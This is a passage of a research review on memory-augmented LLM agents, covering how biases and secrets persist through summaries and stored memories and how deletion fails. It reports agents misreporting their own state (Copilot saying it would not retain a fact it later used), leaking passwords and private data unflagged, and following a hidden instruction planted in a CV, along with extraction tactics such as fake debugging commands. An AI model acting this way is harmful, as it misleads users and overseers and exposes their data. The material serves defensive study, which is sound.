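A summary can pass on an attitude even when it leaves out the words that expressed it. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, tested this with 200 pairs of simulated discussions under Reddit posts about politics. They told the first agent to reply with hostility in one discussion of each pair and constructively in the other, and kept everything else the same. Later agents had neutral instructions and read a running summary of fewer than 80 words, plus the message they were answering. An automatic classifier scored each text for toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the alarm level.

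Every summary passed. Those from the hostile runs averaged 0.085, well under the alarm. Wang and colleagues give an idea of the wording: "the discussion has become heated, with participants expressing strong disagreement". Yet the later agents' replies averaged 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one. The difference between these averages, counting only replies written when the summary had passed the filter, is what Wang and colleagues call the sub-threshold propagation gap:

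gap = 0.141 − 0.001 = 0.140

The researchers call this effect memory laundering. The summary accounted for only part of the 0.140 gap, because the later agents could also see the message they were answering. When the researchers hid that message, the gap fell to 0.097, so most of it remained.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. The main result comes from threads only four messages deep, with GPT-4o-mini writing both the summaries and the replies. In branching discussions the gap was 0.049, and with the smaller model Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.015. The summariser was also instructed to capture the tone of the discussion, which makes it less surprising that the tone got through. A memory system designed to record only facts might pass on less of it.

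Cleaning the messages before they were summarised worked far better than cleaning the summaries afterwards. When the researchers rewrote finished summaries that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, the gap was still 0.086, partly because few summaries looked toxic enough for the filter to catch. When they removed the hostile messages before the summariser processed them, the gap was only 0.0004, and when they rewrote those messages instead, it was 0.0006.

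This is a problem for anyone who waits until Dana leaves to deal with her contribution. The company's best chance to stop her impatience from spreading was in March, before the assistant wrote its first note. Removing her name from the general rule in November edits a finished summary without changing the instruction.

### Private habits and professional settings

Toxicity is a matter of tone, and a rude agent can still give sound advice. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured the settings an agent picks when it uses other software to do a job, which is closer to what happened to Omar.

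Researchers wrote 105 tasks in seven professional fields, including healthcare, finance and law. For each task, the agent got the same request with no memories of the user, with neutral memories, and with memories that showed a trait such as impatience or thrift. The memories were about the user's private life and unrelated to the task. In one case, a user who likes to skim novels asks the agent to merge a large product catalogue. The agent should choose "comprehensive" validation, but the memories bias it towards "quick".

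For each condition, the researchers measured the share of critical settings for which the agent chose a worse value than it had without memories. They define tool-drift as this share with biased memories minus the share with neutral ones. Across eight models, biased memories degraded 38 to 83 per cent of critical settings, and neutral memories degraded 5 to 12 per cent.

The most important result for deletion is that, when the two kinds of memory were mixed, even a small share of biased memories produced nearly the maximum drift. One person in a busy office could therefore have a large effect on a shared assistant. If the company deleted most of Dana's notes but missed a few, the assistant might also behave much as it did before.

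The drift persisted when Dabas and colleagues introduced the preferences through conversation and let Mem0 and two other memory systems select what to store. These systems often left out the personal context and stored the preference as a general instruction. The hypothetical case of Dana depends on that step, which these existing products took without being told to.

The researchers looked inside one model, Llama-3.3-70B, and found that biased memories, such as a remark about how someone reads novels, shifted its internal activity in the same direction as an explicit order to behave with the same bias. In 66 tasks where the model had drifted, they pushed the activity back along that direction, and the model chose the right setting in 49.

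These rates show that drift can happen but not how often it does, because an automated process reworked each scenario over four attempts to get as much drift as possible. Some of the effect also came from memories and settings that shared a word, such as "quick". When the researchers swapped in memories written for other tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85 per cent of its drift but GPT-5.4 kept only 41 per cent. Still, real software has the same weakness. The researchers scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged a tenth of them as susceptible. They then tested 50 flagged tools and 50 others, and induced drift in 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the others. In one case, an agent made public a private code project that was covered by health privacy law.

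Telling the agent to ignore irrelevant memories helped a little. With GPT-5.4, it cut the degradation rate from 50 to 33 per cent, compared with 7 per cent with neutral memories. A separate filter that screened memories for relevance removed every biased one, but only because these tasks kept private life and work apart. On harder cases, it discarded 39 per cent of the memories the agent needed. Dana's preference would be a hard case because she formed it at work and it concerns work, so a filter would have little basis for classing it as irrelevant to an invoice.

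Chat assistants without tools have similar trouble. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models by placing stored memories in the instructions at the start of a conversation, as many commercial assistants do. The median failure rate was 53 per cent on cases designed to make a model bring stored memories into an unrelated subject, and 97 per cent on cases designed to make it agree with a user's stored beliefs when it should have been neutral. Pulipaka and colleagues also searched for cases likely to cause failure, so these figures, too, are poor estimates of everyday behaviour.

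### Copying past answers

An agent's memory also holds its own past work. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that store finished tasks with their answers and look up similar ones when a new task arrives. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the new answer resembled the stored answer, a pattern they call experience-following.

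Whether adding to its memory helps an agent depends on what it stores. One agent answered questions about hospital records by writing code. With a fixed memory of 100 correct examples, it got 16.9 per cent of 2,392 questions right. When it also stored everything it did, accuracy fell to 13.0 per cent, because it copied its own mistakes, stored the copies and then copied those. When it stored only its correct answers, accuracy rose to 38.9 per cent. A driving agent showed the same pattern. An agent that classified network attacks barely showed it, with all three results between 60 and 63 per cent.

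Suppose the office assistant works this way. The first time it tells Omar to pay an invoice without ringing the supplier, it stores the exchange. When another invoice arrives with new bank details, the assistant retrieves that exchange as an example to follow. Dana's influence is now in a record of Omar's question and the assistant's answer, which contains none of her words. The company could delete her messages, her notes and the general rule, and the assistant would still have a precedent for skipping the phone call. This is an extrapolation, because Xiong and colleagues measured accuracy, not caution, but nothing about the copying seems to limit it to wrong answers.

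They also found that deleting stored tasks that had repeatedly led to poor results raised the hospital agent's accuracy from 38.9 to 42.7 per cent. Operators thus have their own reasons to prune memory, but they would choose what to delete by how useful it is, not by who wrote it. If fast answers look like successes because nobody complains about them, Dana's influence would survive every round of pruning.

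### Harmless memories that add up

An agent may become less safe simply because it remembers more, but this is hard to show because its work also changes over time. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the energy company, using emails from January 2000 to August 2001. As the company approached collapse and the emails grew more sensitive, violations such as leaking private information accumulated for agents both with and without memory.

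To separate the two causes, the researchers froze the agent's memory after every 200 interactions and gave the same 40 requests to each frozen copy and to a twin without memory. They counted a failure only if the agent with memory behaved unsafely, the twin didn't, and the unsafe content could be traced to something in the memory. This resembles the comparison behind the counterfactual standard, except that the twin lacks everyone's contributions, not just one person's.

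Failure rates generally rose as memory grew. In a simulated medical practice and a simulated university registrar's office, designs that searched the whole history reached failure rates of about 30 to 50 per cent, while a design that kept only recent exchanges mostly stayed between 10 and 20 per cent. Shuffling the order of past interactions made little difference to most designs, so the content of those interactions mattered more than their order. The 40 requests had already caused trouble in a pilot. With randomly chosen requests, failure rates were lower but still rose as memory grew.

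In a second experiment, the researchers gave OpenClaw and a similar agent 20 routine developer jobs. In each job, the agent's own earlier notes described a workflow that would expose fake passwords if the agent followed it uncritically. With nothing else in memory, no agent exposed them. The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens (roughly 15,000 words) of ordinary, unrelated developer conversation. With all 20,000 tokens added, agents exposed the passwords in 2 to 7 of the 20 jobs, depending on the model and the platform, and none flagged the problem.

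Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that safety instructions have less effect as the surrounding text grows, and that routine talk about configurations and services makes handling passwords seem normal. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. If the first is right, eight months of Dana's ordinary invoices could have weakened the assistant's caution even if she had never complained, and a reviewer checking her messages for harmful content would find none.

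### Three kinds of drift

Besides semantic drift, Lam and colleagues name two other ways an evolving memory can go wrong. In procedural drift, an agent repeats a poor method, such as an awkward workaround for a simple software call, until it becomes a habit. In goal drift, biases accumulated in memory pull the agent's behaviour away from its original instructions. Dana's case has elements of all three. The summaries overstate what she wanted, skipping the phone call becomes routine, and an assistant meant to protect the company from fraud ends up trying to spare its staff delays instead.

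Lam and colleagues argue for these categories but ran no experiments. They leave their main prediction, that drift grows roughly in step with the number of updates unless something corrects it, for others to test. The evidence elsewhere is uneven:

- **Procedural drift** has the best support. The hospital agent that stored all its own work and got worse is a direct measurement of bad habits feeding on themselves.
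- **Semantic drift** has partial support. The severance case shows a summary going beyond its sources, and Wang and colleagues show hostility surviving summarisation, but neither tracks a preference growing stronger over many rewrites.
- **Goal drift** has the weakest support. The tool experiments show stored preferences overriding the needs of a task, but the researchers supplied those preferences ready-made, so there was no gradual movement to observe.

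Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, describes a process much like goal drift. An assistant guesses what a user really wants, and its answer makes that guess part of the conversation. Later guesses build on it until they outweigh what the user is saying now. Yao gives an invented but recognisable example in which an exhausted employee keeps refusing to write a report, and the assistant treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to write it. Yao did not run any tests.

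### Has the agent's ranking of options changed?

A shift counts as a value change only if it lasts and holds across tasks. The tool-drift experiments come closest to showing this. Choosing "quick" over "comprehensive" ranks speed above care, and the same traits had this effect in seven professional fields. But each test was a single request, so the experiments can't show that a shift lasts, except in the sense that the memory would still be there next time. Wang and colleagues measured tone over a few messages. The long histories in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' work mostly led to leaks and unauthorised promises, which can happen without any change in the agent's priorities. The claim that Dana changed the assistant's values is therefore an inference from these partial findings.

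*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) measured values directly and found little movement. It gave simulated people value profiles based on the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, and let them talk to one another. It then compared each one's values in its first two conversations with its values over the whole history. By the stricter measure, only 1.9 per cent drifted with GPT-4o and 6.4 per cent with the small model Gemma-4-E4B. This is a fair reason to doubt that agents pick up new values from just anyone they talk to. It is weaker evidence about Dana's assistant, which had no explicit profile to return to and which she had pressed in one direction for months. Although few individuals drifted, the conversations also had a large collective effect, distorting the overall spread of values in the simulated society.

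Ng and colleagues caution that a change in how an agent describes itself doesn't show that it has acquired a lasting value or that its actions have changed. Tallam found that restoring an agent's old self-description while keeping its memory did not restore its old behaviour. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) therefore examines both what a model says it believes and which action it chooses, before and after it takes in new material.

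None of these experiments properly tested Dana's case. A proper test would run the office's messages through a real memory system twice, once with her contribution and once without, let each copy consolidate for months, and then give both copies Omar's invoice.

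## What remains after a stored memory is deleted

The obvious first step for Dana's employer is to delete her messages. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot can do much the same with a delete button, and the companies explain on their help pages what remains after deletion.

### What the delete buttons do

ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that deleting a chat may not delete a memory that ChatGPT made from it, and that deleting the memory does not remove any mention of the same thing from past chats. To remove one fact, a user has to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, then check the memory summary, archived chats, saved files and connected apps. The summary may omit details that ChatGPT can still use.

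ChatGPT also has a "Don't mention this again" option, which makes it less likely to bring something up but doesn't delete the source. Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats either. If the user later turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats, so a deleted memory could return.

Gemini ties its memory more closely to chats. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) tells users to delete a chat if they want Gemini to stop using it to personalise answers. But deleting the chat doesn't delete copies that human reviewers have already read, which Google disconnects from the user's account. Deleting a shared chat also leaves its public link in place, according to Google's instructions for managing Gemini activity.

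In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version of Copilot, saved memories remain after the chats they came from are gone, until the user deletes them. Turning off the memory feature stops Copilot from using these memories but doesn't delete them, according to Microsoft. The consumer version keeps conversations for 18 months by default, and users can delete them individually or all at once.

Developers who build agents on Claude may have to delete a note twice, because Anthropic's consolidation job leaves the old memory store in place.

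Deletion also takes time. The waiting periods below come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Deleting your ChatGPT account*, and from Google's general retention policy.

| What someone deletes | How long data can stay |
|---|---|
| A ChatGPT chat | Up to 30 days, or longer for security or legal reasons |
| A saved memory in ChatGPT | Up to 30 days in logs |
| A ChatGPT account | Up to 30 days, except for a limited set of data that OpenAI may keep longer |
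| Data in a Google Account | About two months, and up to six months in backups |
| A Gemini chat that a human reviewer has read | Up to three years |

OpenAI makes another exception for chats it has already de-identified and separated from the account, which it doesn't promise to delete at all. Someone in Dana's position may also be unable to delete their own account, because employees who use ChatGPT through a company's Business or Enterprise workspace have to ask the company to do it.

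### Assistants that claim to have forgotten

Many people will tell the assistant to forget something instead of using the settings. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, shows this failing in ChatGPT. A user shared a fact and asked ChatGPT to forget it, but the fact came back in the next exchange.

The user asked Copilot to forget the fact and also removed it from the list of saved memories. Copilot replied that it wouldn't retain the information, but later referred to it because the fact was still in the chat history. Gemini lets people delete individual prompts. The user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, where they lived, but Gemini's replies to other questions still revealed the location.

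The three failures have different causes. The ChatGPT user relied on a request in the chat, the Copilot user deleted one of two copies, and the Gemini user deleted the source but not the answers that depended on it. These are single conversations, so they don't show how often the products fail. But anyone who read the help pages would expect the first two failures, and the companies acknowledged Ohrimenko's reports. An assistant's "I've forgotten that" is generated text, and it isn't evidence of deletion unless the software connects it to an actual deletion.

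Limiting how much of a conversation the model sees doesn't remove information that persists in its earlier replies. Ohrimenko ran a conversation in which the model saw only the last five messages. By the eighth message, the model could no longer see the user's statement about living in Paris, but its answer still reflected that location because an earlier reply, written while the statement was visible, contained it. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, addresses this by tracking which messages influenced which replies and deleting the affected replies too.

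### Copies in summaries

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured how often a deleted secret survives in a summary. They planted canaries in multi-session chat histories. A canary is an invented secret that researchers can look for later, in this case a random code such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829. The agent stored the raw messages, extracted key facts or wrote one-sentence summaries. After each deletion, the researchers asked the agent for the code outright, asked what it remembered about the user, and sent fake debugging commands telling it to print its memory.

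Their Forgetting Residue Score (FRS) is calculated separately for original messages and summaries:

FRSₜ = the average extraction rate from layer t after deletion

The extraction rate is the share of canaries that the agent repeats exactly, and the headline score is the extraction rate for the worse of the two layers. A score of zero means the agent repeated no canaries exactly.

The researchers compared five ways of responding to a deletion request:

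- do nothing
- remove the code from the original messages only
- remove it from the messages and write the affected summaries again
- remove it from every layer
- replace it with "[REDACTED]" in every layer

When the agent stored key facts, cleaning only the original messages left a score of 0.21 with Gemma 3 12B and 0.22 with GPT-4o-mini. The last three methods scored zero.

With Gemma, the score was 0.21 whether or not the originals were deleted. The summariser had dropped most of the codes before anyone asked for deletion, so the score doesn't show that deleting the original works about four times out of five. Deleting the originals made no measurable difference to the codes the summariser had kept.

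Dana's preference would probably survive more often than these codes did, because memory systems are designed to keep details like "wants quick answers", while summarisers tend to leave out random strings. The deletion test also used only 50 chat histories and counted only exact copies, so a paraphrased secret would have counted as a successful deletion.

*AfterDeleteBench* adds a comparison much like the counterfactual standard by running each case twice. In one run, the agent received a secret, the software built a summary, and the researchers deleted the original message. In the other, the agent received a neutral message instead and everything else stayed the same. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single direct question recovered the secret in about two thirds of the runs that had included it and in none of the others, so the agent wasn't guessing.

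The two-thirds figure is weak evidence about real summaries, because the summaries tested were the original messages joined word for word. It may also understate disclosure. A model that followed the instructions would put its answer in a field the scoring program didn't read, so it could print the right code and score zero.

In a further test, no complete copy of the secret survived, so an operator who searched the memory store for it would have found nothing. The researchers stored a region, a word and a number in separate records, along with a public rule for combining them into a code. Qwen and two other models, Mistral and Phi-3, rebuilt the exact code in 62 to 99 per cent of cases.

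### When the agent saves the secret again

An answer based on leftover data can create a new record. Suppose Omar asks the assistant in December how Dana liked her reports, and it answers from an old summary. The memory software may then save their exchange as a new memory, dated after the deletion and with Omar as the apparent source.

*AfterDeleteBench* counts three events separately: the agent reveals a deleted secret, the secret enters memory again, and the agent repeats it in a new session. The paper also tests a filter that compares proposed memories with a protected fingerprint of the deleted text. The filter could stop the secret from entering memory again, but it couldn't undo the disclosure or remove an old summary containing the secret, so the agent could still repeat it in a new session.

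The filter matches only exact text, so even a changed capital letter gets past it. That is good enough for a password if the agent copies it exactly. It would be nearly useless against Dana's preference, which the assistant could rewrite as "keep it brief", "skip the risks" or in many other ways.

### Facts that other records imply

Even if an operator deletes every copy of a statement, other records may imply the same thing. In *MEMCUT*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built 456 secrets into 15 simulated conversation histories, which covered one to three months each and averaged 2,893 turns. For each secret, some messages stated it and about eight others supported it without stating it. For example, a contract names a firm, a filing names the firm's owner, and dinner records name the owner's spouse. A model couldn't work out any of the secrets from the best single supporting message, but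 it worked out 96 to 99 per cent of them from all the supporting messages together.

The researchers deleted the messages that stated each secret and everything the system had derived from them. They then asked a multiple-choice question about each secret under two conditions. In native recovery, the agent searched its own memory for the answer. In residual recovery, the researchers skipped the search and gave the same model every surviving item connected with the secret.

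In the simplest of the five memory designs, which stores raw messages and writes no summaries, native recovery fell from 91–95 per cent to 57–60 per cent. That looks like partial success. But residual recovery stayed between 85 and 99 per cent across all five designs and four models. Zhang and colleagues call the difference, as a proportion of residual recovery, the hidden-risk share:

hidden-risk share = (residual recovery − native recovery) ÷ residual recovery

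The gap was especially wide in a design that retrieves whole sessions rather than single messages. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the agent gave the right answer for 17.3 per cent of secrets when it ran its own search and 98.7 per cent when the researchers supplied the surviving items, so the hidden-risk share was about 82 per cent. A company that tested this agent by asking it questions would conclude that it had forgotten most of the secrets.

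Further deletions helped less than they should have. Deleting the right messages, three on average and never more than five, was enough to break every route to a secret. Yet residual recovery was still 48 to 86 per cent after the researchers deleted the ten messages that the agent's own search ranked highest, and 39 to 76 per cent when a language model chose ten from the search's top twenty. In a follow-up on 144 of the secrets, looking through more candidates reduced recovery more than deleting all of the original twenty, so the search was missing much of the evidence. These systems search mostly by similarity of meaning, so they can miss a message, such as a dinner booking, that helps reveal a confidential deal but doesn't resemble the request to forget it.

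Residual recovery is a demanding measure because the researchers designed the evidence and knew which items mattered, whereas a snooper would have to find them among thousands of messages. A user who asks an assistant to forget a deal also may not want it to delete the dinner booking. But an operator who keeps the booking shouldn't tell the user that the secret is gone.

### Photographs

Images left in storage can also reveal a deleted memory, and a text search won't find them. *MEMLEAK* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a user whose agent stored the preference "prefers warm tropical waters for diving". The researchers deleted the text and every image attached to that fact. Seven of the user's images remained, attached to other facts, including images of a dive watch, a coral reef and a tropical coastline. A model that can interpret images inferred the preference from them.

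To measure how often this happens, the researchers created 38 fictional people with generated images and tested 300 deleted facts. A model recovered 12.0 per cent of them from images attached to other facts. With no images it recovered none, and with images from unrelated profiles it recovered 0.3 per cent. When the operator had forgotten to delete a fact's own images, the model recovered 48.7 per cent.

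The user's remaining text revealed 18.3 per cent of deleted facts. Of the facts that leaked through images, 47 per cent couldn't be recovered from the text. Having a model look for images related to the deleted fact, and deleting those too, cut recovery from images to 2.0 per cent, but the user also lost 21 per cent of the images they had wanted to keep.

Wang and Zhang map the places a fact can spread to, which they call an information provenance graph. It sorts them by how an operator could delete them:

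- **Addressable:** the system can find and delete the item directly, like a text entry.
- **Linked:** the system can delete the item only if it recorded the connection, as with an image attached to a fact.
- **Persistent:** ordinary deletion commands don't target the item. Visual clues in unrelated photos belong here.

They define forgetting completeness as the number of these items that the system deletes, divided by the total. The ratio is useful as a checklist but is a poor measure of harm, because it gives an obscure link the same weight as the full text of a medical note. The persistent group also includes patterns in the agent's behaviour, and Dana's influence on Omar's advice would belong there.

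### Finding the right memory

Deletion can also fail at the start, if the software doesn't identify which memory the user means. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (Yang, 2026) compared 13 memory set-ups on 385 difficult cases and checked whether the deleted text still appeared in the top ten search results. One system, MemPalace, keeps everything word for word by design and has no delete function, so it failed every case.

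Three systems that could delete memories passed between 63 and 68 per cent of cases without a language model to interpret the request. Some failed to distinguish similar identifiers, such as alice@x and alice.smith@x, or to match names written in different alphabets. When Yang added a language model to decide what each request covered, the pass rate rose to about 92 or 93 per cent. The improvement was smaller, 12 to 18 percentage points, on 77 cases written by outside contributors, so the higher figure may overstate how well the method works.

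The software at Dana's company has to identify "Dana", "D.", her email address and "the ops manager" as the same person, without also deleting notes about another Dana in sales.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested requests made in ordinary conversation. Their benchmark, BEMULA, has 50 simulated dialogues and 135 requests of six kinds:

- forget a single fact
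- forget a combination of facts
- forget a whole category, such as everything medical
- forget a conclusion that the user never stated but that other facts imply
- forget a period of time
- replace an old fact with a new one

Each dialogue has a control version with small talk in place of the requests. Without it, an agent that had never stored a fact would appear to have forgotten it. The researchers checked whether the information was gone, whether unrelated memories had survived, and whether the agent could learn a similar fact afterwards. The last check matters because an agent that refused to discuss someone's address couldn't learn the new one when they moved. Finally, the researchers tried to extract the information through role play, yes-or-no guesses and three other tactics.

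None of the six memory systems completed more than 1.5 per cent of the requests from end to end, and most completed none. A model that could see the full conversation did not exceed 1.5 per cent either. Some systems left the information open to simple attacks, while others deleted far more than the user had asked for.

The test treats partial success as failure. It is also demanding for systems whose designers built deletion mostly to keep memory up to date, not to carry out users' requests. But users do make such requests. In any system that turns conversation into notes, a request like "Forget that I live in Paris" is also awkward because it is another message stating that the user lives in Paris.

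### Free pages, soft-deleted vectors and backups

Data can also remain on a disk after the agent has lost access to them. Ohrimenko counts a message as deleted once the model can no longer receive it, even if the bytes still exist. This definition is reasonable if the only concern is what the agent will do next. But under the GDPR, storing personal data counts as processing, so hiding a message from the agent doesn't erase it.

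When someone deletes a row from SQLite, a small database that Yang's memory store uses, the software normally marks the space as free and leaves the old bytes there until it needs the room. Anyone with a copy of the file and a recovery tool may be able to read them. SQLite's secure_delete setting overwrites deleted content with zeros, and its VACUUM command rebuilds the file without the unused space. An operator has to know about these options and also deal with temporary log files, which can contain another copy.

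Many vector databases connect similar vectors in a network, so that a search can move from one neighbour to the next. Removing a vector would break the paths that run through it, so the software may use soft deletion, which marks the vector as deleted and hides it from search results but leaves it in place until the index is next rebuilt. A soft-deleted vector is still content residue, because a model trained for the purpose can often reconstruct much of a short text from its vector.

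None of the experiments on summaries would have detected this. When Chen and colleagues removed a code from the original messages only, they left the old vectors unchanged. They list residue in vectors and caches as something still to investigate.

Deleted data can stay in Google's encrypted backups for up to six months, because Google replaces old copies on a schedule rather than searching them for one person's data. OpenAI may keep deleted library files from company workspaces in backups for up to 30 extra days. An operator can avoid the wait by encrypting each person's data with a separate key and destroying that key on request, which makes every copy unreadable at once. This would work well for Dana's messages but not for the general rule. The assistant merged that rule from several people's notes, so it doesn't obviously belong under any one person's key.

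### Why the figures differ

The measurements range from under 1 per cent to 99 per cent. Wang and Zhang obtained the lowest in another part of their work, where they deleted facts from text-only memories and questioned four systems directly. A fifth system, which deleted nothing and relied on the model not to reveal the facts, leaked 17.0 per cent.

| Study | What the researchers deleted | How they looked for it | Recovered |
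|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang | The stored text of a fact | Asked directly | Under 1% |
| Wang and Zhang | The fact's text and its own images | Gave a model the user's other images | 12.0% |
| Wang and Zhang | The stored fact | Used the user's other text | 18.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | The code in the original messages | Asked in three ways | About 20% |
| Zhang and colleagues | The statement and everything derived from it | Asked the agent, using the simplest store | 57–60% |
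| *AfterDeleteBench* | The original message | Asked once | About two thirds |
| Zhang and colleagues | The statement and everything derived from it | Gave a model all the surviving evidence | 85–99% |

Much of the variation depends on the kind of information. A random code is unconnected to the rest of a person's life, so it can survive only as a copy or in pieces. Chen and colleagues reached zero by cleaning every layer. A marriage, an illness or a business deal also leaves evidence in bookings, invoices and photographs, and deleting every statement of it does not remove that evidence.

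How the operator checks for remaining information matters just as much. If the operator asks the agent, information can seem deleted when the agent's search has merely failed to find it. Reading the memory store directly avoids this error, but it shows what a determined person with access could find, not what the assistant is likely to tell Omar. An operator who wants to know both has to run both tests.

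The top figure, 85–99 per cent, also depends on how Zhang and colleagues built their material. They made sure that other records implied every secret, so the figure doesn't show how many real secrets can be inferred from other records. Wang and Zhang didn't ensure this in their profiles, and 18.3 per cent may be nearer the ordinary rate, although their people were fictional too. BEMULA's 1.5 per cent isn't comparable because it is the share of requests that a system handled properly, not the share of facts that someone recovered.

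Dana's preference is more like the marriage than the random code. She stated it many times, but it can also be inferred from months of records in which she approved invoices within seconds, cut the warnings out of drafts and thanked the assistant for its shortest answers. If the company deleted every complaint and note but kept those records, the next consolidation could produce the note "Dana wants quick answers" again.

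## Deleting everything derived from a record

Searching an agent's memory for Dana's words finds only the notes that still resemble them. A more reliable method uses a provenance graph, which has an arrow from each message or memory to every later memory the agent wrote with it in context. To delete a message and everything derived from it, the software follows the arrows from that message and deletes whatever it reaches, along with the message itself.

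The software has to record which memories came from which records as the agent works. In November, Dana's company can't reconstruct what was in the assistant's context when it merged its notes in June, unless it kept every prompt. There is also little research on this kind of deletion. Ding and colleagues counted 112 works on recoverability among the 435 in their survey, but almost all of the 112 concern a model's weights, not the memories an agent derives.

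### What counts as a parent

The software has access to the model's whole input but can't detect which parts the model used. It therefore needs a rule for drawing the arrows, and *Forget the Lineage* compares two. Under the sound rule, a memory's parents are everything in the model's context when it wrote that memory, including the surrounding conversation and any older memories the software retrieved. Under the attributed rule, the parents are only the items the model seems to have used. In the experiments, these were the three items whose vectors were closest to the new memory's.

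Suppose the assistant writes a note in June about a supplier's delivery dates, with forty messages in view, including Dana's complaint about caveats. Under the sound rule, Dana's request deletes the note. The attributed rule keeps it and may miss her influence, although keeping it looks more sensible because delivery dates have nothing to do with caveats. The supplier might have warned that the dates could slip, and the assistant might have left the warning out because Dana's complaint was in view. Comparing the note with the complaint wouldn't reveal that omission.

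The sound rule is based on the fact that any piece of a language model's input may influence any piece of its output, as Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) note in *GIF*. Security researchers use the same cautious rule to track untrusted or confidential data through agents, and they have encountered its main drawback, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes as "label explosion". Every piece of data ends up labelled as coming from everything, so the labels become useless.

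Štorek and colleagues have instead tried to measure a passage's influence by slightly altering the numbers that represent it and calculating how far the model's predictions move. In one example, a job applicant's CV contained a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, which the model followed. The hidden instruction had 82 bits of influence on the recommendation, compared with 27 for the employer's criteria and 16 for the remaining text.

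*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of a text, to identify which inputs influenced an output. In prompts from 2,103 families of open-source projects, the researchers found that 12 to 14 per cent of the inputs never reached the output. When set to miss about 1 per cent of real influences, their tool correctly ruled out 44 to 66 per cent of the inputs that had no influence.

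But they also proved that a faint signal can't certify that the model didn't use an input. Two of the ways in which measurement fails would affect Dana's case:

- **Confident answers.** Methods like GIF's multiply the signal by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word it chose. If the model is 99 per cent sure of "Pay", only a hundredth of the signal remains.
- **Repetition.** Some methods remove a passage and check whether the output changes. If another passage has the same content, nothing changes. Dana complained for months, so this test could clear her complaints one by one, although together they determined the answer.

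*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes an approach that avoids some of this difficulty. The software estimates which messages influenced a response, then has the model write the response again with only those messages in view. The sound rule can then apply to the shorter prompt. A bad estimate makes the second response worse but doesn't hide a parent, except for any information that the choice of messages itself reveals. The approach requires extra computation for every memory.

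Attribution can still help a reviewer investigate an agent, for example by tracing where the general rule came from. *LMLineage* (2026) assigns each sentence shares of origin, such as 72 per cent from the user's prompt and 28 per cent from the model's own knowledge. But a note must be either deleted or kept, and it isn't obvious which to do when 5 per cent of it is attributed to Dana.

### Deleting every reply that saw the message

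DeLLM, Ohrimenko's system for deleting chat messages, uses the sound rule. Let context(m) be the messages the model had in view when it wrote m, and let context⁻¹(m) be the replies it wrote with m in view. The dependence set of m is:

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′), for every m′ in context⁻¹(m)

The definition recursively covers the message, every reply the model wrote with that message in its context, every reply it wrote with one of those replies in its context, and so on. In Ohrimenko's example, a user says in message 1 that they live in Paris and asks other questions in messages 3, 5 and 7.

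| Reply | Messages in view | Deleted with message 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | Yes |
| 6 | 5 | No |
| 8 | 1 and 7 | Yes |

So Dep(1) = {1, 2, 4, 8}. The user keeps reply 6 and all three questions.

Ordinary chat software would lose much more, because it always shows the model the latest exchange. Each reply would then depend on the one before it, so deleting the first message would mean deleting every later reply. DeLLM therefore doesn't include recent messages automatically. For each question, it retrieves at most five past messages, all with a similarity score above 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match.

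Ohrimenko tested this with 100 invented people who each told the system ten facts and then asked it to delete one. Before the deletion, DeLLM answered every question about that fact correctly. Afterwards it answered 2.5 per cent correctly, close to the 1 to 2 per cent that a model with no memory got by guessing. Answers about the other facts stayed correct. When Ohrimenko merely asked an assistant with an ordinary memory to forget, it still answered at least 96 per cent of the questions correctly.

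Deleting by similarity did much worse. For 20 of these people, a cut-off loose enough to match DeLLM's deletion rate removed so many other messages that only about 26 per cent of the answers about the remaining facts were correct.

Showing the model only five messages lowered ordinary accuracy on conversations between human volunteers, from 84 to 79 per cent with one model and from 76 to 69 with another. It raised accuracy on a longer list of facts about fictional authors, from 68 to 89 per cent and from 82 to 84, probably because the model had less irrelevant text to search through.

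DeLLM links a message to its sources only if the model wrote that message. "I live in Paris" and "I usually run next to the Seine" both come from the user, so they aren't linked. If the first is deleted, the second remains unless the search for matching messages finds it. The tests didn't include summaries. Ohrimenko proposes treating a summary as another derived message and rewriting it from the remaining sources.

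### Withdrawing memories and rebuilding them

Rewriting takes time, and the agent may go on using the old versions while it happens. MemoRepair, which Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, designed for deletions, corrections and changes to an agent's tools, takes everything out of use first. After a deletion it works like this:

1. The software follows the arrows from the deleted record and withdraws every descendant at once.
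2. It works out which descendants it can rebuild from surviving records. It can run a stored calculation again, for instance, or have a model rewrite a summary.
3. It decides which of these are worth rebuilding. A memory can return only if every withdrawn memory it needs returns too.
4. It tests the rebuilt memories and puts those that pass back into use. The rest stay withdrawn.

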